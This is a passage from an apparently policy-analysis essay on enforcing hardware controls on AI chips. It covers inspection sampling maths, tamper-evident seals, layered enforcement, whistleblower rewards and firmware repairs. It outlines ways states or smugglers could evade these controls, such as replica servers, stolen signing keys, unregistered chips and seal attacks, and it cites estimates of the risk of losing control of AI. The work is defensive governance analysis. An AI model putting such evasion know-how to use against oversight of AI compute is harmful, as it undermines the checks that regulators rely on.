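If the follower were as well equipped as the leader but still six months behind, the catch-up time would be only 4.4 months from the start. Two top powers may therefore have much less warning of each other's violations than a leader has of a weaker rival's.

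Gan also distinguishes deterring a violation from stopping one. With the payoffs chosen for the main example, a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation in time is just enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government more worried about the damage from one successful violation would want a much higher chance of detection.

A follower can also catch up with a paused leader without reaching the most advanced AI first. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. As with the uranium for a first Iranian bomb, a violation matters most if the state can gain something important before the other side recovers.

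### What a month of delay is worth

According to the September proposal, the best downloadable models trailed the leaders by six to eight months, which is a useful yardstick for the value of delay. At that pace, the 200 days needed to convert 100,000 chips would be long enough for models as good as today's best to become available to anyone, while five days would make almost no difference. The 50 days left over in the first plan would be between a fifth and just over a quarter of the gap.

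Under an export ban, the leading country benefits from the delay just by continuing its own work. Suppose smugglers bring 100,000 chips into a rival country, where technicians unlock 500 a day. Over the first year, the rival loses about 27 percent of the computing work the chips could have done, even if nobody detects the violation. If the technicians could unlock all the chips in five days, it would lose less than 1 percent.

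During a mutual pause, the leading country does not move further ahead, so the benefit depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger from later AI systems by about 8 percent. Research during the 200-day conversion would cut it by about 43 percent, and research during the five-day one by little more than 1 percent. Gan chose the rate of learning to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, and did not measure these effects.

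In Gan's model, the value of another month also falls as a pause goes on. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe, including losing control of AI, is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by both reduces it to 27 percent, an average drop of about 4.4 percentage points a month. A second year reduces it to 7 percent, an average drop of about 1.7 points a month, and a third reduces it to 2.3 percent.

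These benefits depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone can also stop the danger from the other's AI. If both countries finish their projects independently, the chance of a catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how the time is used. Five years of well-directed safety research on relevant AI systems might reduce the danger more than ten years spent at a low level of capability. The writer estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown that follows the plan well, 50 percent after one that only limits computing power, and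 20 percent with no slowdown. On these estimates, which are personal judgements, using the time well adds more to the chance of a great future than the delay alone does.

The post also warns that a badly managed pause can leave the world worse off than no pause. Governments may use up their political support for restraint, while unused computing power accumulates and makes the next race faster. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a country that started with 100,000 chips would have the computing power of 1.6 million after two years, and could free all of it by breaking the on-chip controls.

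## Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

A regulator that cannot stop a state from tampering with chips it owns may still be able to detect the tampering afterwards. For this to work, the control must be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves marks, and inspectors must look for those marks, which are useless on chips they will never see. If inspectors examine a random sample of chips, they will probably catch a state that has altered many of them, even though the control did little to prevent it.

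Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out this approach for AI. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The aim was to let governments check that nobody had used large numbers of chips for a forbidden training run. At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The chip's owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints with those records.

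Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the firmware. But most physical attacks damage a chip in ways nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors also don't need to examine every chip, because a large training run uses thousands and one of them is enough to expose the run.

The proposal assumes that the chips' owner is covertly adversarial, meaning that it wants to avoid being caught. This assumption fits most cloud companies, and also a state that cheats on a treaty but wants other countries to keep observing it, but not a state that has decided to abandon the treaty.

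Later proposals extend the idea to other equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers separate monitoring devices, such as recorders on the cables between AI servers. These would sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest a minimal version for existing data centres that could be ready in one to three years, possibly using seals, locks and cameras. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. Ideally, testers would also try to defeat the result.

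### The steps of an inspection

The regulator first needs a registry of which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit would start the registry at the factories, because fewer than two dozen in the world could make efficient AI training chips as of 2023. Each company that handled the chips would be responsible for them until it passed them on, and the final owner would report any that it resold or broke.

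To make tampering detectable, each chip or server needs a seal or tamper-evident packaging. The seal must have a unique feature that inspectors have on record, or an attacker could replace the seal with a copy. For each inspection, the regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner as little notice as possible. Inspectors check that they have the right chips, that the seals are intact, and that nobody has altered the parts that enforce the control. They can do this at the data centre, or the owner can remove any stored data and send the chips to a neutral site. The scheme also needs a rule for chips that the owner cannot present for inspection.

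*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a simple version for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces them, would demand the return of randomly chosen chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The main purpose is to show that the chips are still in the country, but trained staff could also look for tampering.

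Removing the chips should not be a great burden. Staff at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 AI chips a year because of faults, and BIS could lend owners spare chips during an inspection. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeits. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

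### How many chips to examine

Let *f* be the share of chips that the owner has altered, *q* the chance that an examination reveals an alteration, and *n* the number of chips in the sample. A randomly chosen chip exposes the owner with probability *f* × *q*. The owner escapes only if this fails to happen *n* times in a row, so

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)ⁿ

| Share altered | Chips examined | Chance if examination always works | Chance if it works half the time |
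|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |

The chance that a sample catches tampering depends heavily on the share of chips the owner has altered and little on the total number, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. A state that alters 500 of its 100,000 chips a day has altered 1 percent after two days and 5 percent after ten. Sampling is therefore best at finding the large conversions that other countries fear most, though it helps them only if they find these early enough to respond.

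If inspectors examine all 300 chips in January, they can't detect tampering in February. Spreading the sample over the year helps. If 1 percent of chips have been altered, examining 25 a month gives inspectors a 22 percent chance each month of finding at least one of them, and the same 95 percent chance over a full year.

Shavit's own formula has the same structure, but *q* includes the chance that a chip saved a fingerprint during the forbidden run. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, that chance is 95 percent over 30 days. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy roughly 3,800 H100s for 30 days, or 3.8 percent of the chips of an owner with 100,000. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy only about 120 chips for 30 days, and inspectors would need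 more than 24,000 examinations a year for the same chance of catching it.

Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, and inspectors who visited only one owner would probably miss it. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 examinations a year. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

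These figures depend on demanding assumptions. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted limit, and researchers have not yet found a secure and efficient way to check an owner's training records against the fingerprints. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because it is hard to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

The simple formula treats every examination as an independent chance to notice the alteration, but a state would probably use the same method on every chip. Suppose the method has a 50 percent chance of leaving no trace that inspectors can find, and that otherwise they find it on every altered chip they examine. A sample of 300 then has about a 48 percent chance of detecting the tampering, instead of the 78 percent the formula gives, and examining 3,000 chips would raise that only to 50 percent. Once a sample is fairly large,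 improving the examinations helps more than adding chips.

Software attacks may leave no physical trace. If an owner unlocks its chips with a stolen signing key, the seals stay intact, and inspectors have to rely on the chips' own logs or attestation, which the attack may also have corrupted.

### When the evader controls the sample

The formula works only if the owner cannot influence which chips inspectors see. An owner who has altered 50,000 of 100,000 chips could show inspectors 300 unaltered ones. The chance of detection would then be zero, although a random sample of only five chips would have a 97 percent chance of including an altered one.

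Random selection doesn't help if the owner can present a substitute. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The replicas had manufacturers' labels and stickers with the right serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to turn the chip on and use its secret key to verify its identity.

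An owner could also keep altered chips out of the registry. If a country has 100,000 chips but declares only 90,000, it can alter the other 10,000, and no sample from the registry will include them. Factory records might reveal the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes comparing a data centre's power use with the amount its declared chips should draw. Ten thousand B200s give off up to 12 megawatts of heat, which would be hard to explain in a declared data centre. However, the comparison cannot reveal chips in an undeclared building.

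The registry would be missing many chips from the start. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. The chips that smugglers have since taken to China would also be missing.

The rule for missing chips also stops owners from passing every inspection by reporting altered chips as broken or lost. If 1 percent of an owner's chips are altered, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. But chips rarely fail just before an inspection. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, if owners report faults every week, the chance that at least one of 300 chips has failed since the last report is only about 3 percent, and the chance that three have is about 3 in a million.

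A regulator should treat a missing chip as a reason to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald would respond to a late or missing chip with further questions or a visit. Shavit would investigate any owner who lost a large number of chips and, as in a financial audit, would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

Owners should also have to hand over their broken chips, since some may have been damaged in developing an attack. At the supercomputing centre's rate, a country with 100,000 chips would replace about 1,350 in three years. If nobody examined the broken chips, the country could destroy another 300 in developing an attack and blame a hot data centre or a bad batch.

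### How well seals work

The IAEA has used metal seals since the 1960s. The traditional version is a copper and brass cap, no larger than a coin, that closes a loop of wire around a container or another object. The cap and its base have unique markings on the inside. According to the IAEA, an inspector first checks the wire and the enclosure for tampering, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters, where staff verify it. Inspectors can verify a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on the spot.

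In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and carried out 3,136 field verifications, according to its summary of that year's work. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. Seals are clearly practical on this scale, but the number of seals checked does not measure how many successful attacks inspectors missed.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports 289 different attacks on seals by a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The seals ranged from cheap, simple ones to expensive electronic ones. The team quickly defeated every seal it tested, using simple methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. Small changes to a seal, or to how people used it, could often make it much more effective, but users almost never adopted them.

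A seal only has to show that someone has opened it, not keep them out as a lock does. An attacker defeats a seal by opening and reclosing it, or by replacing it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) therefore classifies 289 attacks by how careful an inspection they survive. Some fool only an inspector who follows the usual procedure. Others survive a close look at the outside of the seal, or at the inside as well. For about 15 percent of the attacks, the team knew of no technology that could reveal the tampering.

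Inspectors would not necessarily catch the other 85 percent in practice, nor would *q* for a chip necessarily be 0.85. A state would choose an attack from the 15 percent if it could. Inspectors might also do worse than the best available technology, and Johnston and Garcia say that sponsors rarely pay for proper blind tests. When tests do happen, managers often send their best inspectors, who know to expect an attack.

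The seals in these studies also protected things like cargo, doors and containers. An attacker who gets past the seal on an AI server may still have to cut into a chip, and that damage might be visible even if the seal looks perfect. Los Alamos National Laboratory also noted that a defeated seal does not necessarily mean the whole security programme has failed. The results are a strong reason not to rely on seals, but they are weaker evidence that a state could alter thousands of chips without leaving a trace.

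An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an attack until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to remove that evidence. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a later paper by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret and erases it when it detects tampering. The attacker then has to recreate the missing information, which is harder than hiding a scratch. A chip that wipes its keys when it detects tampering works on a similar principle.

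Regulators also have to choose between quick checks and thorough ones. Suppose they have $300,000 for examinations. They could look briefly at 3,000 chips for $100 each, with a 20 percent chance of noticing an alteration, or examine 300 in a laboratory for $1,000 each, with a 90 percent chance. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the quick checks have a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one, and the laboratory examinations have a 93 percent chance. But a state can practise on its own chips until its alterations pass the quick check every time. Sending some of the sample to the laboratory would therefore be safer.

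### False alarms

A scratched seal or a clumsy repair can make an honest owner look guilty. If inspectors wrongly report tampering on 1 percent of unaltered chips, a sample of 300 from an honest owner will produce three false alarms on average and has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. If a dishonest owner had altered 1 percent of the chips and inspectors noticed half the alterations, a sample of the same size would produce between four and five alarms on average, so inspectors would often be unable to tell the two owners apart.

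If a second, more thorough examination of every suspicious chip cleared 99 percent of the false alarms, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest owner would fall from 95 percent to about 3 percent. If it also wrongly cleared one in ten of the altered chips, the chance of catching the dishonest owner would fall only from 78 percent to 74 percent.

Johnston and Garcia explain that, in most uses of seals, a false accusation is about as harmful as a missed attack. Inspectors know this and may hesitate to report what they see. More false alarms are acceptable when reliable laboratory tests are available or the suspicious item is cheap to throw away. AI chips are expensive, but replacing three after an inspection would cost about $90,000 at the illustrative price, which is very little for the owner of $3 billion worth of chips.

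Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop responding, and then break in. An owner of AI chips could damage seals on unaltered chips until inspectors saw broken seals as normal. Charging the owner for each additional examination would discourage this, but it would also penalise careless but honest companies.

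### Access and penalties

In many countries, inspectors could get access to the chips. A data centre in Malaysia that wants more American chips has a good reason to let auditors in, and so does a cloud company that wants to keep its licence. The United States would still have to find the auditors. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS struggles to carry out even its existing checks because its budget is relatively small and its technology is outdated, and they suggest that it accredit private auditors.

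States are more reluctant to let inspectors in. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a conflict between transparency and security, because the openness that shows compliance may also expose military secrets. Satellites and spies can reveal a country's data centres and power supply without its help, but they can't reliably show in detail what its chips are computing. Shavit's neutral inspection site would reduce the conflict, because a military data centre could send a few chips there without admitting foreigners. Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles under the START arms treaties in return for assurance about American missiles. Under an export ban, China would receive nothing comparable for opening its data centres. It would therefore have little reason to let inspectors check the seals on smuggled chips, and the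 seals would achieve very little.

Inspectors can also lose access in a crisis. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) said that for almost a year it had been unable to visit the Iranian nuclear sites hit by military attacks in June 2025. It had therefore lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that seals and cameras are meant to provide, of the nuclear material there. According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the IAEA last had a figure. Any seals still in place might show perfectly whether anyone had tampered with them, but no inspector could examine them.

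According to an IAEA report, Iran had told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Shavit's rule that refusal suggests guilt is therefore harder to apply to states than to companies. A government may refuse because it is cheating, because it fears inspectors will help an enemy choose targets, or both, so other countries can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is cheating.

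Governments then have to decide how to respond. By June 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany had introduced a resolution at the IAEA setting out the steps Iran had to take to return to compliance, according to the UK government (2026). A chip treaty could specify the response in advance, for example by letting the operating licences expire on any chips that inspectors were not allowed to see. This would penalise a state only if it had not already found a way to run its chips without valid licences.

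More inspections cannot make up for a weak response. In an invented example, a government expects to gain $10 billion by secretly disabling the controls on its chips, and would lose $20 billion if other countries imposed sanctions. With a 95 percent chance of detection and certain sanctions, its expected loss is $19 billion, so cheating is not worthwhile. If detection has only a 50 percent chance of leading to sanctions, the expected loss falls to $9.5 billion and cheating becomes worthwhile. Even if inspectors were certain to find the altered chips, the government would still break even.

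## Layered enforcement and the failures that layers share

Layered enforcement uses several different checks so that an evader must defeat all of them. A smuggler can avoid a location check by taking a chip offline, and a state can keep inspectors away from its seals, but another check may still detect the evasion. If this works, no single check has to be unbreakable, including the control on the chip.

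The smuggling ring in the earlier example could spend up to $15,000 a chip on evasion. Suppose breaking the operating licence costs $7,000 a chip, setting up a convincing false buyer costs $5,000, and paying insiders to keep quiet costs $4,000. The ring could afford any two of these, but all three cost $16,000, so it would lose money on every chip.

The costs add up like this only if the ring has to defeat all three checks. If it can find a route that only one check covers, or bribe one person who runs two checks, the extra layers add much less protection.

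### What other layers can see

A chip can prove its identity but not who owns it. Sales and ownership records identify the owner, and they also give a regulator a starting point for investigating when a chip stops responding. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four co-authors suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. They think inspectors could perhaps also trace many of the chips sold before such records began.

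Ansari explains that cloud companies already record, for billing, how many hours each customer uses, on what kind of chip, and how the chips are connected. Customer checks would add the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. However, one provider's records do not cover work done on a competitor's cloud or on chips the customer owns. They are also of little use if the provider helps the evader, as Megaspeed allegedly did.

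Power use and satellite images can reveal a building full of undeclared chips, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Large sites are much easier to detect than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That averages 150 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply, whereas 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would draw about 120 megawatts.

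Software that combines data on power use, network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring alone raises false alarms.

People can reveal things that leave no trace on a chip, such as a forged contract or a secret plan to break the licences. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and supplied the data centres. Any of these people might deliberately report a violation or accidentally reveal it in an interview.

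Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspect's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau and colleagues. The Korea Times reports that the Chinese government called the espionage allegations unfounded. If the officials were right, they had found a connection that neither the chips nor the sales records would have shown.

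### Six layers for a treaty

Baker and colleagues wanted to know how many separate ways states could have of checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty. From a review of earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they concluded that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
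- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others. To do so, it must confirm that the owner's chips did the work the owner reported and that this work followed the rules. It must also rule out unreported work in known data centres and the existence of hidden data centres.

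A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks the layers perform worst. Suppose all the layers together have a 95 percent chance of exposing a false report about a known data centre but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden one. The country will build a hidden one and face a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Baker and colleagues therefore judge the whole scheme by the task it performs worst. Export controls have the same problem. Location checks, inspections and sales records all guard against smuggling, but a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia only has to get past the cloud provider's customer checks.

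The six layers cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The on-chip features and the data recorders might also detect smaller uses, but the other four layers probably could not do so reliably. The scheme also depends on governments writing rules that address the real dangers and acting on violations. According to the paper, both problems need separate work.

States cannot yet rely on most of the layers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they considered, but they expect that evaders could get around the on-chip features, recorders and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could weaken all three at once by involving only a few loyal, closely watched employees in a violation, although intelligence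 agencies could still intercept messages or break into computers. Fewer people may also know about a violation as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### One cause, several failures

Suppose that three layers each miss half of all violations, and that whether one of them misses a violation has no effect on the others. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases a common cause, such as a stolen key, defeats all three together. The layers miss every violation in those cases and 12.5 percent of the rest, so

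share missed = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125 = 21.25 percent

This assumes that each layer misses half of the violations that the common cause does not affect. If the 50 percent already includes the common failures, the three layers together miss about 18 percent.

The next table gives the share missed with different numbers of layers, on the same assumption as the equation.

| Layers | No common cause | Common cause in 2% of cases | Common cause in 10% of cases |
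|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% | 21% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |

If a common cause defeats every layer in 10 percent of cases, adding layers cannot bring the share missed below 10 percent. A regulator that already has six layers would gain far more by making the common cause rarer than by adding four more layers.

The 10 percent figure is also too low if the evader can cause the common failure deliberately. If a state has a 40 percent chance of stealing a key that defeats all three layers, and the theft goes unnoticed, the share missed rises to 47.5 percent, and the three layers together catch barely more than one would.

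Several layers can depend on the same signing key. Firmware signed with a stolen key could ignore the operating licence, produce false attestation reports and perhaps reveal the secret key used in location checks. A regulator might count these as three layers, but one stolen key could defeat all three. Off-chip equipment does not fully solve the problem because, as Baker and colleagues point out, all the technical layers need trustworthy hardware and software. Harack and colleagues describe a workable treaty scheme that includes a data centre both sides have verified. If the results of several layers went through that centre, a flaw there could corrupt them all.

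A false registry can do as much damage as a stolen key, because chips missing from it escape both location checks and sampling inspections. Factory records are a useful safeguard only if someone independent of the registry keeps them and checks the registry against them.

A corrupt official could also defeat several layers, especially at a small agency. At a congressional hearing reported in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers checking the use of American goods abroad. If the same officer vetted a buyer, visited its data centre and judged any complaints about it, a smuggler would need to bribe only one person. Dividing those jobs among three officers would make bribery harder, but BIS may not have enough officers to do this.

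The most serious cause of failure across layers is a government that controls the whole site. It can falsify the power readings, order a local cloud company to lie about its customers, and threaten employees who might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users work together to deceive the inspectors.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they require. Some need little or none from the suspected country, others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about advanced hardware. A government can block the second group by refusing access, which would leave foreign intelligence, satellite images and any on-chip controls it had not broken. Layering therefore reduces the need for a strong on-chip control much more against a smuggling ring in Malaysia than against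 a top power on its own territory.

Layers can also help each other, because defeating one may expose the evader to another. A state that wants to break an on-chip control needs skilled people to find a flaw, and perhaps accomplices at a supplier. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally learn of a change to a chip's design, since the change needs several approvals and the result is tested. An academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A regulator might therefore be able to identify most of these researchers in a cooperating country and give them a safe way to report a secret project.

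If such a project raised the chance that an insider would report a violation from 50 to 70 percent, the three layers in the example would miss 7.5 percent of violations instead of 12.5 percent. Other measures work against each other. Stronger computer security, for example, protects AI models from theft but also makes it harder for a foreign intelligence agency to find evidence of cheating.

### Rewards for insiders: the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

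The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would add a human layer to export controls by rewarding people who report illegal exports to BIS. U.S. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025.

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report, describes a bill under which someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collected. BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set up a secure website for reports, and 60 days to open an investigation into any report it found credible. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation.

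The Senate passed the bill with changes on 20 May 2026, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The vote was unanimous, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Congress Docket also shows that a House committee approved a companion bill in April. The Senate bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law (*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). The Senate bill was not among the three chip bills that The Korea Times listed in November as part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

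An insider's report does not depend on a chip's keys or an accurate registry, so it can succeed when both have failed. Its value depends on how many people know about the scheme. If 100 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 3 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 95 percent. If only ten people know, the same reward raises it from 10 to 26 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they may not do if they all fear the same employer.

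The rewards could be large when the violator is a big company. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told the hearing about settlements of $95 million with Cadence Design Systems and $252 million with Applied Materials. If all of that money had counted as fines under the act, informants could have received up to $28.5 million in the Cadence case and $75.6 million in the Applied Materials case.

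Someone who reports a shell company would get no reward if the company closes before the government collects anything. Reporting a foreign government would bring no reward either, because that government would not pay an American fine. The act could also do little to protect an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory. It would therefore be most useful against the smugglers' suppliers, resellers and cloud companies that have money and operate where American officials can reach them.

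Tips also have to go to BIS, the agency that would handle many of the other layers. If BIS has too few investigators, it may be slow to follow up on tips, chips that stop responding, and suspicious sales. Understaffing is therefore another common cause of failure across layers, even without an attacker.

### The cost of more layers

Critics of layering can object that every additional check takes money and attention from the others. Each check also produces false alarms. Suppose three layers each wrongly flag 2 percent of 1,000 honest data centres. If officials investigate every alarm, they will investigate about 59 of these data centres. If they act only when at least two layers agree, that number falls to about one. But if each layer catches half of all violations, the chance of acting on a real violation also falls, from 87.5 percent to 50 percent. The low 12.5 percent figure for missed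 violations assumes that somebody follows up on every alarm.

Officials can vary their response to alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the owner for an explanation before opening a focused investigation, and considering a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only if doubts remain. A single alarm might lead to a phone call, and two might justify a visit. This keeps most of the benefit of three layers without sending inspectors to 59 honest companies.

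Costs also vary widely between layers. Baker and colleagues think that an accurate check on large data centres might require treaty partners to make and install millions of sensors or recorders, a separate one for every AI chip. A reward programme is much cheaper. IAPS's *Issue Brief*, which supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, expects the programme to pay for itself because penalties would fund it. The model is a programme at the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that helped bring in over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Export cases may bring in less, since many smugglers have fewer assets than Wall Street firms.

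A harder objection is that layering can make it unclear who is responsible. When smuggled chips turn up in China, the manufacturer can blame the reseller, the reseller can blame the data centre, and all three can blame BIS. Each may also take less care because it expects the others to catch violations. If each layer therefore missed 70 percent of violations instead of 50, three independent layers would together miss 34 percent, more than a single well-run check that missed 30 percent.

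A regulator can reduce this problem by making one organisation responsible for each layer and testing the layers separately, for instance with staged smuggling attempts. It can also set clear duties to report. The Chip Security Act would combine location checks with such a duty for manufacturers, Asianet Newsable reports. A manufacturer that failed to report a suspicious buyer could not then use the location check as an excuse.

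Baker and colleagues propose something similar for treaties. A cloud company or host government should normally discover a violation on its own computers or territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one would suggest it was involved. This works better for companies than for governments, because a regulator can demand a company's internal records to find out what it knew, while a government accused of hiding a data centre can claim ignorance and keep its records secret.

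## Repairing a broken control, and outlasting the break with new chips

When someone breaks an on-chip control, the manufacturer can often repair it, and can sell new chips without the same weakness. The break then affects only the chips that the repair cannot reach, which make up a smaller share of the world's computing power every year.

### What a manufacturer can repair remotely

Faults in software and lost keys are usually repairable, while faults in the circuits or the enclosure usually mean new hardware.

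| What the attacker has | Repair | What the repair cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware flaw | New firmware, and a higher minimum version number | Chips that never install it |
| The key that signs licences, if its public half is in the firmware | New firmware that accepts only a new key | Chips that never install it |
| The same key, if its public half is wired into the circuits | New chips | Every chip made for that key |
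| The secret key of one chip | Removing that chip's identity from the list of valid ones | The chip can still compute, but nobody will believe its reports |
| A flaw in start-up code that the factory fixed in the chip, or a way through the enclosure | New chips or new enclosures | Every chip already sold |

The second and third rows show that a part that is hard to alter can also be hard to repair. In the firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. If someone steals the matching private key, the regulator can create a new key pair, and the manufacturer can put the new public key in its next firmware release. In Petrie's later off-switch design, the public key is permanently built into thousands of circuits, so neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can replace it.

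Someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can also give altered firmware any version number, so chips need a way to stop accepting that key. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among the chip's security features, but a chip still has to receive the instruction to revoke the key.

### How an expiring licence forces an update

An expiring operating licence gives chip owners a reason to install firmware that only closes a loophole, which few would otherwise hurry to do. The issuer renews the licence only if the chip's attestation report shows that the chip is running the repaired version and can no longer load the old one. With the security module that CNAS sketched, users "would have no choice but to update". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring an update about every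 three months and letting the authorities shorten the interval in an emergency.

If licences last 90 days and expire evenly over that period, half of the chips whose owners obey the rules must install a repair within 45 days, and all of them within 90. An intact chip that never reconnects uses up its allowance and stops working. But if an attacker has already disabled the licence check, the chip doesn't need a renewal and can keep running for as long as its owner keeps it offline. Expiry can force an update on a compromised chip only if the flaw is elsewhere and the licence check still works, which is an argument for putting the check in a separate component.

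An owner can also leave intact chips on the old firmware and break them later. The repair may even help attackers, who can compare the two versions to see what the manufacturer changed.

Shorter licences speed up repairs but need more memory. The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, about a week of constant use at 1.7 gigahertz, so a chip that never stopped running would need nearly 270 licences in five years. The chip has to record each one permanently, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits for this. At one bit per licence, 60 bits would be enough for one licence a month for five years.

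Licences that count clock cycles also don't expire while unused. An owner could save them up and keep running old firmware after the issuer had stopped renewals. Petrie therefore suggests issuing new licences only when the chip can prove that it has used the earlier ones.

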